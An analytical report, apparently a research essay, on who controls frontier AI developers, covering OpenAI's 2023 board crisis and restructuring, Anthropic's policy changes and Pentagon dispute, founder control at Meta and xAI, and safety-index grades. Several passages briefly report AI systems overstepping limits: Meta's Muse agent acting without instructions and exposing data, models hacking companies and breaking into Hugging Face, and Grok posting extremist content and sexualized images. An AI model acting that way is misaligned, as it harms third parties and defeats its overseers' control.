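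Sutskever and the three outside directors had come to distrust Altman. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

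The four directors dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, on a call that Sutskever had scheduled the evening before. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that the board told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, shortly afterwards but did not notify other investors, and that OpenAI's managers learned the news from the public announcement. Brockman, whom the directors had also removed from the board, resigned that day along with three senior researchers.

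Microsoft and several investment firms began pushing for Altman's return on Saturday. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to join them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. More than 90% of the staff eventually signed, including Sutskever, who apologized publicly for his part in the dismissal.

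Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, four days after his dismissal (Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired*, 2023). The company soon had a new three-person board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to keep a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Metz (2023).

The directors had the legal power to refuse the employees' demands, but they would then have been running a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft would have had both the staff and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its job offer made the employees' threat to quit credible, because they could leave together and continue the same work. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a reported valuation of $86 billion,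 and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

The board also gave employees little reason to support it. OpenAI's management told them that Altman's dismissal was not a response to anything about safety, security or finances, and called it a breakdown in communication. Employees who cared most about the mission therefore had no stated safety concern to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the new board. Stokel-Walker notes that it found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision to remove Altman. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish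 the full review.

This makes the episode an imperfect test of whether guardians can stop a dangerous model. However, trust and safety are hard to separate when a board depends on the chief executive for information, as the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals suggests. The board might also have done better if it had lined up a permanent successor, warned Microsoft and explained its reasons to the staff, though any of these steps would have given Altman time to organize against it.

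### OpenAI tries to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with stock in the business and money for charitable work, but no control over the company. SoftBank had made new funding depend on a change in OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit's directors could approve the plan themselves, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court if they believed the plan would misuse charitable assets.

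Opponents tried mainly to persuade those two officials. Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and charities argued that no sum of money could replace the nonprofit's power over how OpenAI developed AI. In February 2025, Musk, who had already sued OpenAI, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the bid, but the offer made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth little.

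OpenAI gave up this part of the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, credited discussions with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. The October 2025 settlement put that control into written conditions.

The attorneys general succeeded partly because investors were in a hurry. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years, and OpenAI needed the restructuring to secure money it had already planned to spend. The directors in 2023 had no similar advantage, since their opponents could get what they wanted by leaving. The attorneys general negotiated in private, so it is impossible to tell how much the public campaign contributed.

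Investors still gained a lot, including the end of the profit caps. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She also warned that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) is more critical. It argues that the nonprofit used to exist mainly to govern the business, but now resembles European foundations that own a competitive company and give away its profits. The nonprofit has announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

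### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. In March 2025 a federal judge refused his request to block the restructuring while the case was pending. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, six months after the restructuring closed.

The nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. They found that he knew of OpenAI's plans by 2021 and had three years to sue, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk promised to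 appeal, PBS News reported.

Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict therefore does not vindicate the restructuring, but it does show how hard it is to rely on a donor to protect a mission. Musk had to prove that he had a valid claim of his own and had brought it in time, and he owned a competitor that would have gained if OpenAI had lost. The attorneys general could intervene before the restructuring took effect and did not need to show that it had injured them.

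The trial was still useful to outsiders because it forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath. Without it, the public might not know that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

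A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter industry standard unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
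- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful rival, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners. "Highly capable" also refers only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

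Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons, so the results were weak evidence for persuading governments to act. Political support for safety rules was also weaker than the company had expected. And some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report from the research organization RAND that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was not currently possible.

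Anthropic also argues in the policy that if the company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has merit, because a pause by one developer does little to reduce the danger from the others. But any developer in a race could make the same argument, whatever its mission, and Anthropic admits that the situation the argument describes had not yet arisen. Anthropic removed the promise before it had to give up anything large to keep it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless.

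Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. These reports give outsiders more evidence than the old policy did, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if that evidence is worrying.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees therefore had a right to give their opinion but no veto. They could have pressured the directors they had chosen, but the trust gained its board seats in stages and may not yet have chosen a majority of the board. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the trust.

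The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected in private and lost. Even a trustee who cared only about safety could have accepted the argument about less careful rivals. But the trustees' job is to protect the mission, so they had good reason to explain their view publicly when the company dropped its best-known safety promise. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

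### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Their dispute was about Anthropic's rules for customers, which are separate from its safety framework.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut the model down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

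In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws had not anticipated.

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. OpenAI then signed its own contract with the Pentagon, as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s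 feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes.

The $200 million agreement was small, equal to about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though revenue was lower in February. The order to contractors was a much bigger threat because it could have driven away many private customers. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

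Fortune (2026) interviewed six investors and found them divided over the refusal. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, and another respected the company's principles but thought it was unrealistic about America's adversaries. Many of Anthropic's investors supported the refusal.

Hegseth objected that unelected executives should not have a veto over military operations. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. The objection is serious for anyone who worries about one founder's judgment governing AI, because Amodei would have been deciding how an elected government could use a powerful tool. But the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

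### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and set aside one of the two designations and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" on a possible contract.

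The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work for the government, even with good intentions, and that Anthropic could do this when training new versions of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

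Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government nearly unchecked power over contractors. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

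The government has continued to work with Anthropic elsewhere. Lin noted that several agencies discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company in the spring, and cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### The trust or the founders' convictions

Eldar and Ørberg suggest that legal structure helps explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon and OpenAI did not. OpenAI can present a defense contract as income that its nonprofit will spend on good causes. Anthropic's trust receives no share of the profits, so the company has to defend each contract as consistent with its mission of safe AI.

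Their explanation is plausible, but the known facts fit equally well with a simpler one, that Anthropic refused because of Amodei's own beliefs. He had called for strict limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay, before the ultimatum. Lin describes Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy speaking for the company in the negotiations, and does not mention the trust. A founder with the same beliefs and a majority of the votes could have refused without a trust.

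The trust may have helped without anyone seeing it. Its directors may have assured Amodei that he would keep his job, or investors may have thought it pointless to press a board they could not control. But there is no public evidence that investors tried to overrule the refusal, so the trust's protection against them was not tested.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not isolate the effect of structure, because the companies also have different leaders. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when it signed its contract, so a mission-bound structure is not enough to produce a refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

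Within three days, Anthropic dropped its demanding pause commitment and accepted heavy punishment to keep its limits on weapons and surveillance. Because the trust was in place both times, it cannot explain the difference, but the executives' beliefs can. They thought that pausing alone would achieve little and that the limits were essential. This suggests that the founders' convictions explain both decisions, although trustees who shared those beliefs would have wanted the same outcomes.

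There would be better evidence of the trust's effect if Amodei had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and the trust's directors had stopped him, or if investors had tried to force him to accept and the trust had protected him. No such disagreement between Anthropic's founders and its trust has become public.

### When formal power worked

The outcomes depended less on who had the legal right to decide than on whose cooperation the decision required.

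| Episode | Who had formal power | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Altman returned and most of the directors responsible left | Staff could move to Microsoft together |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | The nonprofit's board, with attorneys general able to sue | The nonprofit kept control, and investors got ordinary shares | OpenAI needed to avoid a long legal fight |
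| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic dropped the commitment | Competition, with no visible opposition from the trust |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic's executives and board | Anthropic kept its limits and lost military business | The founders believed in the limits, and many investors supported them |

It is usually easier to block a change than to run a company against the wishes of its employees. In 2023 the directors wanted OpenAI to carry on under a new leader, which it could not do without its staff. The attorneys general only had to make it hard for OpenAI to go ahead with its restructuring. They did not need the staff's cooperation, and employees who resigned in protest could not have taken the charity's assets with them.

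OpenAI's safety committee has some of the same advantage, because it can halt a release without finding a new chief executive. But the employees and investors who defeated the board in 2023 could also pressure the committee, and a halt might have to last for months. Anthropic's trustees are in a weaker position, because their directors might have to replace a chief executive whom the staff supported, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023. The trustees also lack the backing of a public official with the powers that the attorneys general have over OpenAI's charity.

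## Case histories of founder decisions at Meta and xAI

Disputes over who decides seldom become public at Meta or xAI, because nobody inside either company can outvote its founder. Evidence about founder control therefore comes from what Zuckerberg and Musk decided and what happened next. Their best-known decisions aren't a fair sample, since the press mostly covers failures and very large sums. Companies without a controlling founder also spend heavily and release flawed products, so each case raises the question of whether another board would have acted differently.

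Meta's board is more usefully compared with one whose independent majority the founder could not replace. An independent majority alone is not enough for the comparison, because nearly all of Meta's directors already count as independent but keep their seats only with Zuckerberg's support.

### Meta's spending on superintelligence

Goldman (2026) reported that Meta fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. That year Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and spent billions of dollars on a hiring spree, according to Heath's *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026). Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably settle whether it empowered individuals or replaced large parts of society.

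The hiring cost much less than the data centers. Newsday reported that in October 2025 Meta expected capital spending of $70 billion to $72 billion for the year and warned of a larger increase in 2026. Zuckerberg told analysts he wanted to be sure Meta was "not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). He also said Meta was building capacity early in case AI reached important milestones sooner than expected (PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*).

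Meta's shares fell 8% after the market closed that day. The plan was probably the main reason, but The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025) notes that Meta also reported a one-time tax charge of nearly $16 billion.

Zuckerberg persisted, and by October 2026 Meta expected to spend at least $135 billion that year. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capital projects, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. This time the shares rose more than 5% because investors were pleased with revenue growth of 26%, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

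Other technology companies behaved much as Meta did, so founder control may not be what let Zuckerberg ignore impatient investors until they changed their minds. Gerut cites an analyst's estimate that the sector's infrastructure spending would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Meta's share would rise by about 97%, from roughly $71 billion to $140 billion, while the rest of the sector's spending would rise by 95%, from about $333 billion to $650 billion. Some of the other companies have controlling founders too, but Microsoft does not. A board that Zuckerberg could not replace might have approved the money in stages, but it could easily have approved the same total.

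Buying chips does not harm the public directly, but the spending helped keep Meta in the frontier AI race. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model. Because of the unilateralist's curse, another developer whose releases depend on one person's judgment makes a harmful release more likely. The spending therefore probably increased risk, unless Meta turns out to be much more careful than its rivals.

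### Non-voting shares to pay for it

The spending led to a dispute in which Meta's independent directors did bargain with Zuckerberg. In late 2025 Meta decided it needed outside capital for AI. Selling ordinary shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's votes. Meta had long offset such dilution by buying back stock, but it had stopped doing so to save cash. He was still far from losing his voting majority, since Meta could have raised about $700 billion first, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

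Zuckerberg wanted cash for his philanthropy and for a proposed California wealth tax without giving up control of Meta. He negotiated for months with a special committee of directors who had no stake in the outcome. The talks were contentious at times, and the committee discussed resigning if the talks failed. One member, Tony Xu, the head of DoorDash, disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not impair his judgment.

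In October 2026, Meta announced an agreement to create a new Class C share with no votes. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they already own. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his immediately, but can sell the rest only if he gives up an equal number of voting shares. Later distributions of Class C stock also depend on "extraordinary stock price targets", according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). Companies through which Zuckerberg holds his stock approved the change by written consent the day before the announcement, so Meta held no shareholder meeting.

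If the new shares trade at the same price as the old ones, selling that first fifth would reduce Zuckerberg's stake in the company from 13.4% to about 12.1% and leave him with the same 60.6% of the votes. Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta will also be able to issue shares to make acquisitions, pay AI recruits or raise cash without diluting his votes, so future spending on AI no longer threatens his control.

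The committee had influence because Zuckerberg had a personal interest in the deal, which triggered Delaware's rules on controlling shareholders. Those rules do not cover an AI budget or a model release. The directors negotiated how much of his stock he could sell while keeping his votes, and he kept control of Meta's AI.

### The policy on releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A mistake in releasing weights is therefore harder to correct than a mistake in a product that runs on the company's own computers.

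Meta began publishing model weights in 2023, and in 2024 Zuckerberg argued publicly for doing so. He was more guarded in a July 2025 letter, where he warned of new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) interpreted this as a possible retreat. In early 2026, Meta seemed to have given up open models for proprietary ones, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*.

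In August 2026 Meta changed its policy again. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to release those of a more capable model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Zuckerberg told Axios that he was more worried about centralized control of AI than about any of the specific risks other people discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also presented open models as a way to challenge the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were getting close to the American frontier.

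The argument has some support. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems after a security incident, and defenders may need tools that no company can withdraw. His approach to biological weapons is weaker. He argues that misuse has been rare and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear, but adjusting then would not remove the weights already on other people's computers.

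Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the August announcement. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control a far more capable system.

Meta's retreat from open weights in 2025 reduced the risk of an irreversible mistake, and its return to them increased that risk, though probably not by much for a model as small as Glimmer. An independent board could have required Meta to state in advance which test results would rule out publishing a model's weights, so that the policy depended less on how worried Zuckerberg was that year. Founder control is not necessary for a company to choose open weights, since OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, also published some in August 2025.

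### Grok's extremist posts

xAI's Grok chatbot answers questions publicly on X, so its errors spread quickly. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to have staff monitor Grok around the clock, to tighten its review of changes and to publish the prompt.

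Less than two months later, in July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologized. It said an update had exposed Grok to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours, and blamed instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked after Grok insulted the country's president. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the Hitler posts.

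Musk's role in the July failure is uncertain. He had publicly complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media, and a few days before the failure he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. These statements show that he wanted a less conventional chatbot, but not that he approved the faulty instructions. He said afterwards that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

No board could have noticed a change to the instructions in time to stop the first posts. But after May, independent directors could have asked for proof that the new review process worked, and held back Grok 4 in July until they had an explanation. Users and journalists pressured xAI into a correction by drawing attention to the posts, which they could do because the posts were public. They would have had much more trouble discovering that a model gave dangerous chemistry advice in private conversations.

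### The sexualized images

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from one week and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it studied, according to Computer Weekly. Most of these people appeared to be women. Users also reported some images of children.

Governments responded within days. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*). Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

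Musk called the British moves "any excuse for censorship" and posted an image of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a bikini, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. But two or three days after Ofcom's announcement, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to all users, but only where such images were illegal.

The last condition is the clearest evidence of what changed Musk's mind, because he could have banned the images everywhere if he had come to think they were wrong. An independent board could have ordered a worldwide ban, or switched off the feature in the first week while staff worked on a fix. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom welcomed X's measures but continued its investigation, and that Britain's privacy regulator opened another.

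Outside correction is rarely as fast as it was with Grok. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica, a data privacy scandal that became public in 2018, and Meta planned to appeal. The harm from Grok was visible and already illegal in many countries, which made quick action easier. Regulators may have neither advantage when a model has a new and dangerous ability.

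### xAI's mergers with X and SpaceX

In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, which gave it access to X's data and users. Musk said the two companies' futures were "intertwined", Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The combined company planned to concentrate on data centers in orbit, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*.

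Musk led both companies in each deal, so he had an interest in the price as both buyer and seller. The SpaceX terms gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had been worth only $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion and their fifth $230 billion. SpaceX's other owners would have lost $80 billion to them. Independent directors could have hired their own advisers, bargained over the price or refused the deal.

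Musk had been on both sides of a deal before, when Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016 while he was chairman of both. Shareholders sued, and in 2022 a Delaware judge criticized his involvement in the process but found that Tesla had paid a fair price. The suit lasted for years and concerned only money. Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* notes that NASA, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies have some authority to review their contractors' mergers for security risks. These agencies could use a review to ask about the safety of the AI business, but those that depend on SpaceX's rockets may be reluctant to do so.

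xAI's merger with X in March 2025 probably made the image scandal worse. An independent social network could have suspended Grok, or threatened to end its contract with xAI, when users began using it to undress people in images. After the merger, the chatbot and the network had the same owner, so no separate company had a reason to insist on a fix.

The SpaceX merger's effect on risk is harder to judge. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, as Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports, while the Starlink satellite internet service brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue. A parent company with other income can afford to delay a model, and it also has more to lose from a disaster. But because of the merger, Musk no longer has to persuade investors to fund xAI by itself, which was one of the few chances for outsiders to set conditions. Since he shows little sign of wanting to go slower,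 losing that check probably matters more than the extra financial security.

### Evidence of restraint

The best evidence of restraint by either founder is Zuckerberg's August 2026 promise to share authority over releases. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He invited other developers to do the same, noting that their chief executives also have extensive authority over releases.

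Heath calls this a meaningful internal check but notes that Zuckerberg's votes still effectively determine who sits on the board. The promise also gives directors less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has, because approving criteria and reviewing compliance do not necessarily include the right to stop a release. Even so, if directors found that a model had failed the criteria, Zuckerberg would have to knowingly overrule them to release it, and they could resign in protest.

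Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's statement that Meta had held back its Muse agent, software that acts for users across their accounts. A delay of months is a real sacrifice in a competitive market. But a Russian news report, Монахова's *Цукерберг требовал ускорить запуск ИИ-агента Muse*, gives the opposite account, that he demanded a faster launch even though Muse was making mistakes and was unsafe for users in tests. Both could be true if he accepted a delay at first and then lost patience.

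Muse's security problems make the delay look less impressive. Immediately before the launch, Meta rushed to fix a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases (Koebler, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, 2026). In November, Muse was acting without instructions, and Meta employees worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data (Reuters, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, 2026). OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face that same year, so failures of this kind are not unique to founder-controlled companies.

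Government pressure may also have changed Zuckerberg's position on federal review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review. By August, Zuckerberg was proposing that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training. Officials would see models earlier, but he designed the proposal to avoid delaying releases.

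Musk has shown restraint more clearly in the policies he supports than in his products. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he founded xAI the same month. In August 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed, even though it would have applied to xAI and so went against his immediate commercial interest. He seems willing to accept limits that also apply to his rivals, and Anthropic now describes its position on slowing down in the same way.

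## Comparisons of safety conduct across developers

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two mission-bound developers, get better safety grades than Meta and xAI in the broadest comparison of AI companies. The gap is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from who controls the companies.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and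 anything below 0.7 is an F.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored highest in five areas and OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment. Both got a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade in that area. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system.

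Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more tests, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk controlled these companies throughout, so founder control cannot explain why one improved and the other got worse. Part of xAI's fall may come from a change in method, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms area, one of three in which xAI got an F. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey.

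The grades also predate several events. After June 3, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zuckerberg promised to let independent directors review releases, and Anthropic's founders took a majority of the general vote. Anthropic's B for governance, the highest grade in that area, therefore applies to its earlier structure.

### Practices at five developers

The reviewers' comments give a better idea of what separates the companies. The grades in this table come from the Index.

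| Developer | Control | Safety framework | Testing before release | Outside review | Disclosure, including of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust elects most directors; founders have most general votes | B−: the most detailed | C+: strong on misalignment and automated AI research | Reviews of its risk reports, but no independent audit of its tests | B+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit appoints the directors | C+: executives can override the internal safety group | C+: covers the widest range of risks | Varied outside testing, some of it paid for by OpenAI | B− |
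| Google DeepMind | Owned by Alphabet, whose founders have most votes | C: unclear who can halt a release | C+: less detailed reporting | Some outside testing paid for by Google; no formal audit | B− |
| Meta | Founder | C−: gives the board no power over releases | D+: no tests for manipulation | No process for auditing its framework | D+ |
| xAI | Founder, through SpaceX | D: nobody has clear authority to decide | D−: no data on automated AI research | No audit or oversight body | D |

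The grades for safety frameworks use criteria that SaferAI, a research nonprofit, developed for its own ratings. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable limits, what safeguards it applies and who is responsible. Even the best frameworks rarely state their limits as numbers, so an outsider often cannot tell which test result would require stronger safeguards.

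At OpenAI, executives can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release. None of the other four developers has an equivalent body with members outside the operating company's board. The committee is the clearest example in the table of a mission-bound structure adding a check on releases.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also the only two of the nine companies that have published a whistleblowing policy. This may be one of the more useful differences, because trustees and nonprofit directors depend on employees to tell them about problems. But the reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all treated dissenters worse than they had promised in their policies, and judged Meta most harshly because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

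No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished evaluating a model only after its own staff were using it widely. The delay is a serious gap because a model can do damage before its release, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face.

### Promises to pause

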